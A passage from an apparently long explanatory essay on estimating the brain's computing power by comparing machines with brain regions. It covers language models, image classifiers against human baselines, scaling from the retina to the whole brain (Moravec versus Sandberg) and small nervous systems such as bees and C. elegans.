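| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.05e11 | 3e12 | 3e13 | 3e14 |

These estimates cover only the cortex. The cortex makes up most of the brain's volume, so scaling them to the whole brain by volume would change them little. Scaling by neuron count would multiply them by about five, because most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum.

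Every figure in the table is below 1e15, which fits Drexler's conclusion. But the highest is 600 times the lowest, and the models differ in quality as well as in how much arithmetic they use. DeepSeek-V3 did better than GPT-3 on most tests with about a fifth of the arithmetic per token, so the order of the figures doesn't match the models' ability.

### Knowledge, speed and idle weights

Any value of the human-level factor is hard to defend for language models, which know more than any person. Byrnes guessed that GPT-3, compressed to 100 gigabytes, held 100 times as much information about grammar, vocabulary, celebrities and insects as one human does. A model with only one person's knowledge might then need far fewer weights, which would put the factor below 1. Cannell found the guess implausible because people are more capable than GPT-3.

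One reader objected that Byrnes's post had assumed the answer by taking a 2022 language model to store everything needed for human-level language. The reader thought that how much capacity this takes was the hardest part of the question. Another reader mentioned Kim Peek, an American who memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that the text alone might take up about 3 gigabytes. In 2024 he raised his limit for what an adult brain stores from 10 gigabytes to 100.

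Language models also fail where people don't. They can state falsehoods fluently and lose track of long tasks that a person would finish. Byrnes thinks people are ahead mainly when they have to work out how to do something new to them. If more compute at running time would fix these failures, the human-level factor is above 1. But the factor is undefined if the failures come from the training method, because then no amount would fix them.

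Speaking speed is also a doubtful basis for these estimates. People read about twice as fast as they talk, and using reading speed would double every figure in the table. Many recent models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A model that wrote 100 hidden tokens for each one it showed would need 100 times the compute to answer at the same speed, which would raise the highest figure in the table to 3e16. Nobody knows how many tokens correspond to the thinking a person does between sentences.

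Finally, the estimate depends on which weights are counted. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 6.7e11 total weights, but it uses only about 3.7e10 for each token. Counting every weight would raise its estimate 18-fold. The smaller number is the right one for estimating FLOPs, because idle weights take up memory but add no arithmetic.

The same choice arises for the brain, where only some neurons in the language network fire for any given sentence. The weights a model uses should therefore be paired with the network's share of the brain's activity, as Drexler proposed, but the 1% and 10% in the table are shares of tissue. Brain scans can't easily measure the share of activity, because they show how much blood flow in an area changes between tasks, and most of the brain's activity continues whatever the task.

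## When a machine does the same task as a brain region

Every estimate so far assumes that a machine and a part of the brain do the same task, but people have meant different things by "the same", and stricter standards lead to much higher estimates. Moravec compared descriptions of what a vision program and the retina do, while Baccus wants a model to predict the retina's spikes.

### Four standards of sameness

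Under the loosest standard, a machine does the same task as a brain region if it performs the same kind of operation, even poorly, such as finding edges or naming what is in a photograph.

A stricter standard is equal accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with agreed answers. But a machine can match people's average score while failing on different items, and it can do much worse than people on new kinds of items. An even stricter standard requires the machine to make the same errors as people and to handle unfamiliar inputs as well as they do.

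The strictest standard is that the machine produces the same output signals as the region, so that it could in principle replace the region.

| Standard | Retina, FLOP/s | Labelling ten photographs a second, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of operation | 1e9 (Moravec) | 4e9 (smallest EfficientNet) |
| Equal accuracy on a benchmark | no benchmark exists | 1e10 (EfficientNet-B2) |
| Same errors, and equal success with unfamiliar inputs | no comparable test | 2e12 to 4e12 for partial success with unfamiliar inputs |
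| Same output signals | 1e13 to 1e14 (networks that predict spikes, not yet perfectly) | no network has come close |

The last entry is empty because the best image classifiers predict only about half of the explainable variance in the visual cortex. The other vision figures span a factor of 1,000, and the retina figures span a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. Whole-brain estimates scaled up from these figures differ by the same factors.

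Carlsmith wanted to know how much compute is enough for human-level performance. For his purpose, a network must handle unfamiliar pictures as well as people do, because that is part of seeing well, but it doesn't need to make the same mistakes. Mistakes that people don't make still matter, because they are one sign that a network got the right answers in a test by methods that don't work elsewhere. If so, its compute may be too little for the wider task.

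### One annotator's score

Carlsmith took EfficientNet-B2's score of 94.9% with five guesses as roughly human-level. This equals the published human score, which comes from one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that this annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 others, choosing up to five of the 1,000 categories for each. The annotator missed the right label on 5.1% of them. Another annotator, who practised on only 100 images, missed it on 12.0% of 258 images.

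GoogLeNet, which won that year's competition, had an error rate of 6.8% on the first annotator's images and 5.8% on the second's, so it did slightly worse than the well-practised annotator and much better than the other. If the human standard is the less practised annotator's 88%, even the smallest EfficientNet exceeds it, scoring 93.3% with less than half of B2's arithmetic. ImageNet includes more than 100 breeds of dog, and someone who can't name a breed may still see the dog well.

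The official labels are also unreliable. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that for nearly a third of the images containing several objects, the official label doesn't name the object that people consider the main one. Networks still predict the official label much more often than they would by picking one of the objects at random, so they have presumably learned some of the data set's conventions. Allowing five guesses removes most of this problem, but it makes images of a single object too easy, because a network can guess wrong four times and still be marked correct.

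Researchers have tried to correct the labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected suggested labels from several networks and kept the official label wherever every network agreed with it. Five people then checked the suggestions for each of the remaining 24,889 of the 50,000 test images. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) used expert labellers and merged overlapping categories. It also notes that some images have no correct official label.

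These faults matter for compute because the last few points of accuracy require so much arithmetic. If part of CoAtNet-7's gain over B2 comes from learning which of several objects the official label names, counting all its extra arithmetic overestimates the compute needed to match human sight.

The estimates also combine an accuracy and a speed that come from different conditions. Shim gave Carlsmith the rate of ten images a second, but also said, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Won Mok Shim, August 7, 2019*, that an image may be harder to recognise when others come just before and after it. Carlsmith noted that people take much longer than a tenth of a second to assign ImageNet labels. A network that labels ten images a second with 94.9% accuracy therefore does something no person has done, and an estimate based on it may be too high.

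### What ImageNet leaves out

Even 30,000 categories may be too few, because people also recognise particular things. Carlsmith cites an estimate that people know about 5,000 faces on average, and he adds that they recognise particular objects, such as their own mug. Storrs told Open Philanthropy that counting categories is close to impossible, because people see at once that something is a chair and also how it differs from other chairs. For a very rough number, she suggested multiplying the number of common nouns by 100 or 1,000 recognisable examples of each.

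With 10,000 nouns and 1,000 examples of each, there are 1e7 categories. B2's final layer combines about 1,400 values to score each category, so scoring them all would take 1.4e10 multiplications, 14 times as many as the whole network now uses. But a program could choose the noun first and then score only that noun's 1,000 examples. That takes 11,000 scores, or about 1.5e7 multiplications, 1.5% of B2's total. So this many categories needn't raise the estimate much, as long as the earlier layers pick out the details that distinguish one chair from another.

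Later networks have also closed most of the gap in image resolution by using larger images. Adversarial examples are harder to allow for. These are images altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gives a wrong answer, such as calling a school bus an ostrich. Some unaltered photographs have the same effect. Carlsmith considered it an open question whether people are similarly vulnerable. Storrs wasn't surprised that networks are fragile, because she thought training a network only to name objects doesn't lead it to develop the kind of robust description the brain uses. If she is right, networks need different training, and nobody knows how much extra compute that would take.

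Networks also used to do badly on ordinary photographs from outside their training set. Carlsmith reports that the networks ObjectNet's creators tested in 2019 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on other benchmarks. A year later BiT-L, which needs about 2e12 FLOP/s to process ten images a second, included the right label in its top five guesses for 80% of ObjectNet images.

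In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared people and networks on distorted images. According to Carlsmith, they showed people each picture for 200 milliseconds. The networks were more than five percentage points better than people on images like those they had trained on, but people generally did better on the distorted ones.

### Newer networks on unfamiliar images

The best networks have since caught up with people on this kind of test. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argued in *LAION-C* that older tests had become too easy, because networks now learn from huge collections of web images that already include blurred and noisy ones. They devised six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. Nineteen people sorted the distorted images into 16 broad categories, in 11,400 trials, and 58 networks did the same task.

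On three of the distortions, the best network did far better than the best person. On the other three, the two were about equal, though people beat every network when the researchers cut the image into the most extreme vertical lines. The researchers picked the best network separately for each condition, so the result doesn't show that any single network matches people on everything.

The design of one large network in the study, a ViT-Huge, gives an idea of the compute involved. It divides an image of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 patches, and each of its 32 layers does about 2e7 multiplications per patch:

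576 patches × 32 layers × 2e7 = 3.7e11 FLOPs

Comparing the patches with one another brings the total to about 4e11 FLOP per image, which is 400 times B2's count, or 4e12 FLOP/s at ten images a second. A human-level factor of 400 falls between Carlsmith's middle and highest values, and it comes from a real network. Using it in his middle case would raise the whole-brain estimate fourfold, to between 4e15 and 4e16 FLOP/s.

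People had 2.5 seconds to look at each image and two more to answer, which suggests that 400 is too high. If one run of the network replaces 2.5 seconds of human looking, the network needs to run only 0.4 times a second, and the compute falls 25-fold, to 1.6e11 FLOP/s.

Li and colleagues also gave the ViT-Huge further training on images with the same six distortions. Its average accuracy across the distortions rose from 57% to 88%, with no change in the amount of arithmetic it did per image, so its earlier failures came from its training and not from a lack of compute. This shows that a network's failures are a poor guide to how much bigger it needs to be. It doesn't show that the network sees as people do, because the retrained network probably relied on cues that people don't use.

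Networks' errors haven't become more human in the same way. Researchers measure this with error consistency, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means people and networks fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means their errors overlap no more than chance would produce. Li and colleagues found values between 0 and 0.4, the same range as for older networks. They suspect that the strong networks use many cues at once, probably including background pixels.

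The same calculation works for the 2014 competition. Of the 1,500 images, the well-practised annotator missed 76 and GoogLeNet missed 102. They had 30 misses in common, compared with about 5 expected by chance. They agreed on 92.1% of images, against 88.8% expected by chance, which gives an error consistency of 0.30. The two tests used different images and rules, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that machines' errors became more like people's over the eleven years.

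*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an earlier set of human and network answers to distorted images, sorting the distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy. No network agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. But when a network and a person both mislabelled a moderately difficult image, several networks chose the same wrong label almost as often as another person would. Networks trained on pictures together with text were the most consistently similar to people.

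Xu and colleagues also found that people often did better than networks on heavily blurred images. They plotted the average for each family of networks, while Li and colleagues looked at the best networks, which may explain why the two studies give different impressions. Neither study used adversarial examples, so neither tested the gap that Carlsmith described on them.

### Whether regions have separate tasks

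Better benchmarks can't settle whether the region has a task of its own for the machine to match. Kording doubted that it does. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019*, he said that the traditional view, in which V1 detects edges and V4 picks out colour and curvature, was dying out. Researchers who look for a signal that matters to an animal tend to find it all over the brain. For example, rewards explain more of the activity in the primary motor cortex than movement does, even though that area is supposed to control movement.

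Kording also had a theoretical reason. People know many different kinds of things, and a brain made of areas that each do one simple thing would have nowhere to store them. He accepted that there is some specialisation, since sound explains more activity in the auditory cortex than in the visual cortex. But he thought the literature exaggerates it, because a paper that names the brain area for romantic love is easier to publish than one that lists ten more things an area responds to.

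V1's wiring fits his view. Shim noted that V1 sends more connections back to the thalamus, the relay that brings it signals from the eyes, than it receives from there. When a drawing's perspective makes one of two equal shapes look larger, activity in V1 reflects the apparent size. The brain also extracts different information from the same picture depending on what the person is trying to do. Shim thought researchers might be able to say what percentage of V1's anatomy the simple feedforward account covers, but that it would be much harder to say what percentage of its function the account covers.

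Meister was just as sceptical about regions deep in the brain. He told Open Philanthropy that he did not expect much success from attempts to assign a role to each small piece of brain, because the pieces are so interconnected that a signal injected into one turns up in many others.

Carlsmith's wheelbarrow example shows that the task share depends on which jobs you count and how you weigh them. On a smooth path, a wheelbarrow carries about as much as a packhorse, so it seems to automate all of what the horse's legs do. But it automates none of it if you count pulling a plough or climbing a bank, which it can't do. No amount of research on horses would determine which fraction is correct.

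Shared work causes a similar problem even when the list of jobs is known. Suppose a region does ten tasks, which all need the same description of the scene. Producing that description takes 90% of the region's capacity, and each task takes another 1%. Removing photograph-labelling would free 1% of the capacity, but a region that only labelled photographs would need 91% of it. If a machine labels photographs with 1e10 FLOP/s, dividing by the first share gives an estimate of 1e12 FLOP/s for the whole region, and dividing by the second gives 1.1e10 FLOP/s.

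The machine only labels photographs, so 91% is the right share to use only if it also builds the full description of the scene, as Storrs guessed people do before they name an object. A network that relies on backgrounds and textures may skip that step, and its FLOP count would then cover little of the 90%. The tests of unfamiliar images and error patterns help show whether a network takes such shortcuts, since one that did would probably fail where people don't.

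### What a rough match can support

The objection is weakest for circuits close to the senses and muscles. Meister thought researchers can state the retina's function almost unambiguously, and he said much the same of the circuits that produce the rhythm of walking, whose output can be measured in the muscles. A task share of 1 makes sense for these circuits if the machine reproduces their whole output, which Moravec's program didn't.

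For the cortex, the usual reply is that the estimate needs only a lower limit on the share of the region's work that the machine does. If a classifier does at least 1% of V1's work, V1 needs at most 100 times the classifier's compute. The wheelbarrow example is an objection to this reply too, because a share with no true value has no lower limit either.

We can ask a similar question without the fraction. Carlsmith's middle case gives the visual cortex 1e14 FLOP/s. At ten images a second, that would run 10,000 copies of B2, or 25 networks as large as the ViT-Huge, each with different training. Could some such collection do everything the visual cortex does, including judging depth and materials and working out what a person could pick up? Engineers could try to find out by building one, and each network that took on another part of vision would count as evidence.

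Kording's account of vision shows why the answer is still uncertain. He said that a visual system has to supply whatever information the rest of the brain needs, such as whether a hand could grasp a water bottle and hold it there. Nobody has a list of those needs, and he thought the only way to find them all was to build a system that learns all the relevant parts.

Even so, Kording used the functional method for a low estimate. By his figure, half of the brain's hardware is for vision, and he noted that computers already solve much of vision with modest compute. He suggested that the other half may not be especially difficult either, and that the hardware of 2019 may already have been enough. Using such a large region partly avoids his own objection, because many of the signals between visual areas stay inside it. Storrs was also fairly optimistic about rough figures, and thought it possible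 to estimate the compute for the necessary parts of V1's work to within a couple of orders of magnitude.

### Arithmetic, board games and seeing

Even a perfectly matched task can give a misleading estimate if the brain is bad at it, which is why Carlsmith avoided arithmetic. Suppose a person takes 100 seconds to multiply two ten-digit numbers, using a tenth of the brain. A computer needs one FLOP for the same task. The functional method then gives an absurdly low capacity of 0.1 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

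The error comes from assuming that a task needs as much computing as the brain uses to do it. A person multiplies by holding digits in memory and recalling facts learned at school, which is a roundabout way to do what a chip does in one step. Software that imitates one computer chip on another wastes capacity in a similar way. Carlsmith mentions an attempt to simulate the 6502, a simple processor from the 1970s, transistor by transistor. The simulated chip ran at about 1,000 cycles a second on a computer that ran at about a billion, so judging the computer's speed by the simulated chip would underestimate it by a factor of about a million.

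Board games have the same problem. A program can play noughts and crosses perfectly using a table of fewer than 6,000 positions, but playing Go as well as strong human players takes vastly more compute. A person may concentrate just as hard on either game, so the two games would give very different estimates of the same brain's computing power. Kording noted that people took chess and multiplying large numbers as strong signs of intelligence until machines did both fairly easily.

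The amount of computation the brain uses to recognise objects is more likely to reflect how hard the task is, because natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve the tissue involved. A machine may still need less. Meister pointed out that the brain uses huge numbers of neurons to represent one variable, probably because single neurons are unreliable, a problem chips don't have. He expected machines to match human thinking with less compute than scaling up from the retina would suggest.

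The tasks used for these estimates differ in how long selection has had to shape the brain for them. Hearing and the control of movement are as old as vision. Speech is much more recent but probably old enough for selection to have had an effect. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so the brain may read and translate text less efficiently than it sees. If so, Drexler's estimate of 1e13 FLOP/s from translation is probably too low, for the same reason that an estimate from arithmetic is. The error is probably far smaller for translation, because translators rely mostly on the abilities they use for speech.

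## Scaling from one region to the whole brain

The last step of the functional method is to multiply the compute of a machine that matches a brain region by a scaling factor, which depends on how you measure size. Carlsmith's factors for the retina, based on mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use, range from 1,000 to 1,000,000. The table applies them to three retina estimates: Moravec's 1e9 instructions per second for detecting edges and motion, and the 1e13 and 1e14 FLOP/s of the networks that predict spikes in salamander and primate retinas.

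| Measure of size | Brain ÷ retina | From 1e9 | From 1e13 | From 1e14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 | 4e16 to 1e18 | 4e17 to 1e19 |
| Neurons | 1e3 to 1e4 | 1e12 to 1e13 | 1e16 to 1e17 | 1e17 to 1e18 |
| Synapses | 1e5 to 1e6 | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1e18 to 1e19 | 1e19 to 1e20 |
| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 | 4e16 | 4e17 |

The whole-brain estimates range from 1e12 to 1e20. The choice of retina model accounts for a factor of 100,000 in that range, and the choice of scaling factor accounts for the remaining factor of 1,000.

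The neuron factor is a range because it isn't obvious which cells to count. The retina has about 1e8 signalling cells, most of them photoreceptors. Excluding the photoreceptors leaves tens of millions, which moves the ratio from 1,000 towards 10,000. Baccus suggested to Carlsmith that for bright light it might make more sense to count only the 5 million cones.

To scale by synapses, Carlsmith divided the brain's 1e14 to 1e15 synapses by Sarpeshkar's count of 1e9 for the retina, which gives a factor of 1e5 to 1e6. He couldn't trace the origin of the retinal count, and it works out to only ten synapses per retinal cell. If the retina had 1e10 synapses, the factor would fall to between 1e4 and 1e5, and the top of the whole range would fall from 1e20 to 1e19.

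### How big is a retina?

Carlsmith's factors for scaling from the retina to the whole brain by mass or volume vary 25-fold, almost entirely because estimates of the retina's size differ. Everyone takes the brain to be about 1,500 grams or 1,500 cubic centimetres. Moravec used a retina of 0.02 grams and rounded his factor up to 100,000. Sarpeshkar used 0.4 grams, which gives 1,500 ÷ 0.4 = 3,750.

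The table adds Sarpeshkar's dimensions to Moravec's two sets. The last row is a check based on the size of the eye.

| Source | Area | Thickness | Volume | Brain ÷ retina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | under 1 cm² | 0.5 mm | under 0.05 cm³ | over 30,000 |
| Moravec, 2000, without light detectors | about 3 cm² | 0.1 mm | 0.03 cm³ | about 50,000 |
| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | 25 cm² | 0.16 mm | 0.4 cm³ | 3,750 |
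| Size of the eye | about 11 cm² | 0.16 mm | 0.18 cm³ | about 8,500 |

A human retina lines most of the inside of the eye and has an area of about 11 square centimetres. The eyeball is about 24 millimetres across, so its whole surface is about 18 square centimetres. Sarpeshkar's figure for the area of the retina is larger than that. It may cover both eyes, in which case the factor for one retina doubles to 7,500. Moravec's 1998 figure is only about a twentieth of the eyeball's surface.

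Multiplying Moravec's 1e9 instructions per second by 8,500 gives 8.5e12 for the brain, close to the 1e13 he published in 1988. He could object that the light detectors shouldn't count because they do no edge detection. Leaving them out by using his thickness of 0.1 millimetres raises the factor to about 14,000 and the estimate to 1.4e13, still about a seventh of his later figure.

The energy factor also depends on the estimate of the retina's size. Sarpeshkar assumed that the rods weigh 0.2 grams and multiplied this by the rate at which a gram of them uses ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. This gave 2.1 milliwatts for the rods in the dark. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so a factor of 4,000 implies about 5 milliwatts for the whole retina. If the retina weighs 0.18 grams instead of 0.4, its power falls in proportion and the factor rises to about 9,000. Mass, volume and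 energy then all give a factor of nearly 10,000, but they agree mainly because all three depend on the same estimate of the retina's size.

### The exchange between Moravec and Sandberg

In March 1998 several people commented on the article in which Moravec scaled up by volume. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) questioned the link between computing power and progress in AI. Anders Sandberg, who later worked with Nick Bostrom on the compute needed to emulate a brain, questioned the scaling.

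Sandberg objected that the retina and the brain can't be compared by volume because they have different tissue under different constraints. The retina has to be a flat sheet, which makes its connections longer, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute far more in the same space. He preferred to compare neuron counts. With 1e11 to 1e12 neurons in the brain and 1e8 in the retina, he got a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

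He concluded that Moravec's figure for the brain might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but his own factor implies that it was too large. Multiplying 1e9 by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 1e12 to 1e13, below Moravec's 1e14. The upper end of Sandberg's range for the number of neurons was also too high. The endnotes to Carlsmith's Open Philanthropy report cite a 2009 study by Azevedo and colleagues, which found about 86 billion neurons in an adult man's brain. The best available method for counting neurons involves dissolving the tissue into a uniform soup and counting the cell nuclei.

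Moravec agreed that the retina was not typical, and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent of it. But he thought volume or mass was a far better guide than neuron count. He argued that evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one neuron twice the size, and that both use the same amount of material and energy. Brains should therefore get as much useful computation as possible from each unit of volume, however many neurons that takes. He suggested that one neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each.

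He also conceded that his method could be wrong in either direction. Vision matters a great deal to survival, and the retina has to be thin enough for light to pass through it, so evolution may have packed more computation into it than into average brain tissue, which would make his estimate for the brain too high. But the rest of the brain doesn't have to be transparent, and this freedom may have allowed better designs, which would make his estimate too low.

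Moravec's argument has a gap, because natural selection favours tissue that helps an animal survive and reproduce, and computation per gram is only one of the things that determine how much tissue helps. A region that mostly stores memories might help enough to outweigh its drawbacks while doing little arithmetic. The argument also supports scaling by energy at least as well as scaling by volume, because Moravec counted metabolism among the drawbacks of tissue, and some tissue uses much more energy per gram than other tissue.

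Sandberg made a second estimate that didn't involve the retina. He divided the cortex into about 1e8 columns, groups of around 100 neurons that he treated as single units. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 1e14 links. At 100 spikes per second per link and one instruction per spike, that comes to 1e16 instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. The result is sensitive to rounding because the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns. Sandberg started from 30 billion neurons, which makes 3e8 columns and would raise the estimate to 9e16.

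Moravec replied that counting switching events was not a useful way to measure computation, because a circuit's structure greatly affects how much switching it needs to produce a given result. He thought only the final computation mattered, "not the fuss in doing it". This argument supports the functional method in general, but it doesn't help choose a scaling factor, since scaling by volume also assumes a fixed relation between tissue and results.

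### The cerebellum as a test case

The cerebellum is useful for comparing the two men's measures because it holds about 80% of the brain's neurons in about 10% of its mass. According to Carlsmith, it has about 69 billion neurons and weighs 154 grams, while the cerebral cortex has only about 16 billion neurons and weighs 1,233 grams. The table scales Moravec's 1e9 from the retina to each region, using the retina's weight of 0.18 grams from the check above.

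| | Retina | Cerebellum | Cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1e8 | 6.9e10 | 1.6e10 |
| Mass | 0.18 g | 154 g | 1,233 g |
| Tissue per neuron, billionths of a gram | 1.8 | 2.2 | 77 |
| Instructions per second, scaled by neurons | 1e9 | 7e11 | 1.6e11 |
| Instructions per second, scaled by mass | 1e9 | 9e11 | 7e12 |

Scaling by amount of tissue and scaling by number of neurons give about the same answer for the cerebellum, whose neurons are nearly as small as the retina's, but the answers differ about 40-fold for the cortex. Moravec and Sandberg therefore disagree mostly about whether a cortical neuron, which has 40 times as much tissue as a retinal one, also does much more work.

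Energy use suggests that a cortical neuron does more work than a cerebellar one. Carlsmith puts the cerebellum's share of the brain's energy below 10%, because it has about a tenth of the brain's mass and its tissue seems to use less energy per gram than the cortex does. If the cortex uses about 80%, in line with its mass, each cortical neuron uses at least 30 times as much energy as a cerebellar one. Natural selection tends to remove waste, so the extra energy probably supports extra work.

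Mass probably overstates the difference, however. About half the weight of the cortex in these figures is white matter, long fibres that carry signals between distant areas without processing them much. The retina has little tissue of this kind. Counting only the grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and most synapses, would reduce the tissue per neuron in the cortex to about 20 times that in the retina.

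A few people are born without a cerebellum, and some reports describe only mild effects on their intelligence. If computing capacity were proportional to neuron count, these people would be missing four-fifths of the brain's capacity, which is hard to reconcile with nearly normal intelligence. But the condition can impair movement, some people with it have severe cognitive impairment, and other researchers dispute the reports of the mildest effects.

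The loss of other tissue can have small effects too. Carlsmith cites a study of 71 people who had a hemispherectomy, an operation that removes or disconnects one half of the cerebral cortex, to control severe epilepsy. In 34 of the 53 patients with comparable scores, IQ changed by less than 15 points, even though the operation takes away close to half the cortex by any measure of size. The epilepsy may already have disabled much of the removed half, but it is still risky to infer a region's share of computation from what people can do without it. Carlsmith kept the cerebellum in his estimates because some human tasks, such as neurosurgery and calligraphy, probably depend on it.

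The cerebellum also inflates estimates that start from V1. The LessWrong estimate based on CoAtNet-7 scaled up by 307 to cover all the brain's neurons, most of which are in the cerebellum. A more careful calculation would scale by neurons within the cortex and by mass for the rest:

1.6e10 ÷ 2.8e8 = 57 for the cortex, and 57 ÷ 0.82 = 70 for the whole brain

The estimate falls from 8e15 to about 1.8e15 FLOP/s, close to the 2.6e15 that scaling by volume gives. The same correction would divide Carlsmith's estimates from the visual cortex by about four.

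### How the retina differs from the cortex

No measure of size can account for differences in what the tissue does. Some of the differences Carlsmith lists would raise the compute needed per gram or neuron of the brain, and some would lower it.

By the counts above, the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and the retina about ten. If compute scales with synapses, scaling by neurons or mass gives too low an estimate. But the retina uses 25 to 250 times as much energy per synapse as the brain, judging by the ratio of Carlsmith's synapse factor to his energy factor. Many neurons in the early sensory systems release their chemical signals continuously, whereas a synapse in the cortex is mostly active only when a spike arrives, which Carlsmith assumes happens just 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. A program that matched a cortical synapse would probably need much less arithmetic per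 second than one that matched a retinal synapse. Scaling by synapses alone, which produces the highest figures in Carlsmith's range, is therefore likely to overestimate the brain's compute.

The cortex also has more recurrence than the retina, and Baccus thought this might be the trickiest difference. A backward connection takes no more arithmetic than a forward one, but a recurrent circuit may pass signals around several times before its output settles. If it took five rounds where the retina takes one, the compute per connection would be five times as high.

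Learning also pushes the estimate up. The retina is probably less able than the brain to change its connections with experience, and Carlsmith considered this difference especially important. Learning might only double the compute, as several of his experts assumed. A more elaborate model by Benna and Fusi, in which each synapse has several variables that change at different speeds, might multiply it by 2 to 30, though Carlsmith was very uncertain about this range.

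Chichilnisky expected the retina and the rest of the brain to differ in plasticity only by degree. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky, January 23, 2020* (2020), he thought plasticity takes a lot of resources to build into any circuit and makes malfunctions more likely, so evolution would have provided it only where its benefits outweighed these drawbacks. If he is right, part of the brain may be almost as fixed as the retina, and adding computing power for learning at every synapse would make the estimate too high.

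Individual neurons may also be more complicated in the cortex than in the retina. Some retinal cells compute within their dendrites, the branches that receive signals, but the best-known examples are the large pyramidal cells of the cortex. Carlsmith cites a network by Beniaguev and colleagues that predicts the behaviour of a detailed simulation of one such cell using about 1e10 FLOP/s. The salamander network's 1e13 FLOP/s for a whole retina comes to about 1e5 for each retinal neuron, which is 100,000 times less. That gap is far larger than the 40-fold difference in tissue. Beniaguev's network may do much more arithmetic than the cell's function requires, because it has to reproduce a simulation that includes a great deal of biological detail.

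The retina's specialisation could instead make the estimate for the whole brain too high, even if the figure for the retina is exact. Sandberg pointed out that the retina is highly optimised and has a stereotyped layout, which could bias the estimate. A circuit that does the same job all the time can use every cell, while much of the cortex is idle until a task requires it. Drexler likewise assumed that average brain tissue is less active than a working retina.

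Like Meister, the retina expert Chichilnisky had some sympathy for scaling up from the retina. He called the retina a very reasonable "null hypothesis" for the brain, meaning the assumption to hold until evidence contradicts it. He said that findings about the retina tend to be repeated in the brain 20 to 40 years later. For example, retina researchers recognised a couple of decades ago that different cell types do distinct computations, and cortex researchers reached the same view much more recently. He also saw no reason to expect some types of neuron to be radically simple and others radically complicated.

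Chichilnisky admitted that, as a retina expert, he was biased towards thinking the retina is valuable to study. His argument also concerns the kind of model needed for neurons more than the amount of arithmetic. Two circuits could require the same kind of model even if one has a hundred times as many connections.

### Small nervous systems

Researchers could avoid extrapolating from one region to the rest of the brain by studying a whole animal with a small nervous system. If a machine could do everything the animal does, dividing the machine's operations per second by the animal's number of neurons would give a figure per neuron. Repeating this for animals with nervous systems of different sizes would show whether that figure stays constant.

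The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped their connections. Carlsmith estimates that the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a standard, detailed model of how neurons fire, takes about 1.2e6 FLOP/s per neuron, or about 4e8 FLOP/s for the whole worm, which a phone can supply. Yet Stephen Larson, who works on the OpenWorm project to simulate the animal, told Open Philanthropy that no model captured even half of the biological behaviour of its nervous system. Carlsmith concluded that compute was not the main barrier. The worm can't yet be used to calibrate the scaling factor, because no machine matches its nervous system, so there is no compute figure to divide by its 302 neurons.

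Researchers have done better with parts of small nervous systems. One giant neuron that helps locusts jump away from approaching objects seems to combine its signals using logarithms, multiplication and addition. If a program applied such a formula directly, with 30 operations per step and 100 steps a second, it would use 3,000 FLOP/s, not counting the work of adding up the neuron's inputs. That is 300 times the ten instructions per second that Moravec's program allows for each neuron in the retina, which fits his view that a large neuron can do the work of many small ones. But this is a single case, and researchers chose to study this neuron partly because it does something interesting.

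Moravec's rankings of robots against animals don't help here, because he extrapolated them from the retina. He compared robots that ran on 10 MIPS to insects partly because both were easily confused, but that is only a similarity in how they fail. A blocked corridor or a shifted bar code could stop the robots, much as a trail bent into a circle can trap ants.

Honeybees would allow a proper test, because researchers can train them with sugar water to tell pictures apart. An engineer could give a program the same pictures and the same number of lessons, and find the least compute it needs to learn as well as the bees. A bee's brain has about a million neurons and weighs about a milligram. The table shows the compute that each retina estimate predicts for a bee's whole brain.

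| Retina estimate | Bee's brain, scaled by neurons | Bee's brain, scaled by mass |
|---|---|---|
| 1e9 (Moravec) | 1e7 | 6e6 |
| 1e13 (salamander network) | 1e11 | 6e10 |
| 1e14 (primate network) | 1e12 | 6e11 |

Bees could help choose between the retina models, whose predictions differ by a factor of 100,000, but not between Moravec's and Sandberg's measures, which give nearly the same predictions because bee neurons are about as small as the retina's. EfficientNet-B2 needs 1e10 FLOP/s to label ten photographs a second, a thousand times what Moravec's retina figure predicts for a bee's whole brain. Telling two patterns apart is much easier than sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, so a far smaller network might be enough. A bee's brain also has to control flight and find the way home, so even if a network exactly matched a bee on pictures, we would still need to know what share of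 the brain that task uses.

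## How better algorithms lower the estimates

The machine's operation count is the only term in a functional estimate that can be measured exactly, but it depends on the program. If a new program does the same job with a tenth of the arithmetic, the estimate for the brain also falls to a tenth, even though the brain hasn't changed. Image classifiers and chess programs, which people have used both to estimate the brain's computing power and to check the estimates, now need far less computation to reach a given standard.

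### Image classifiers since 2012

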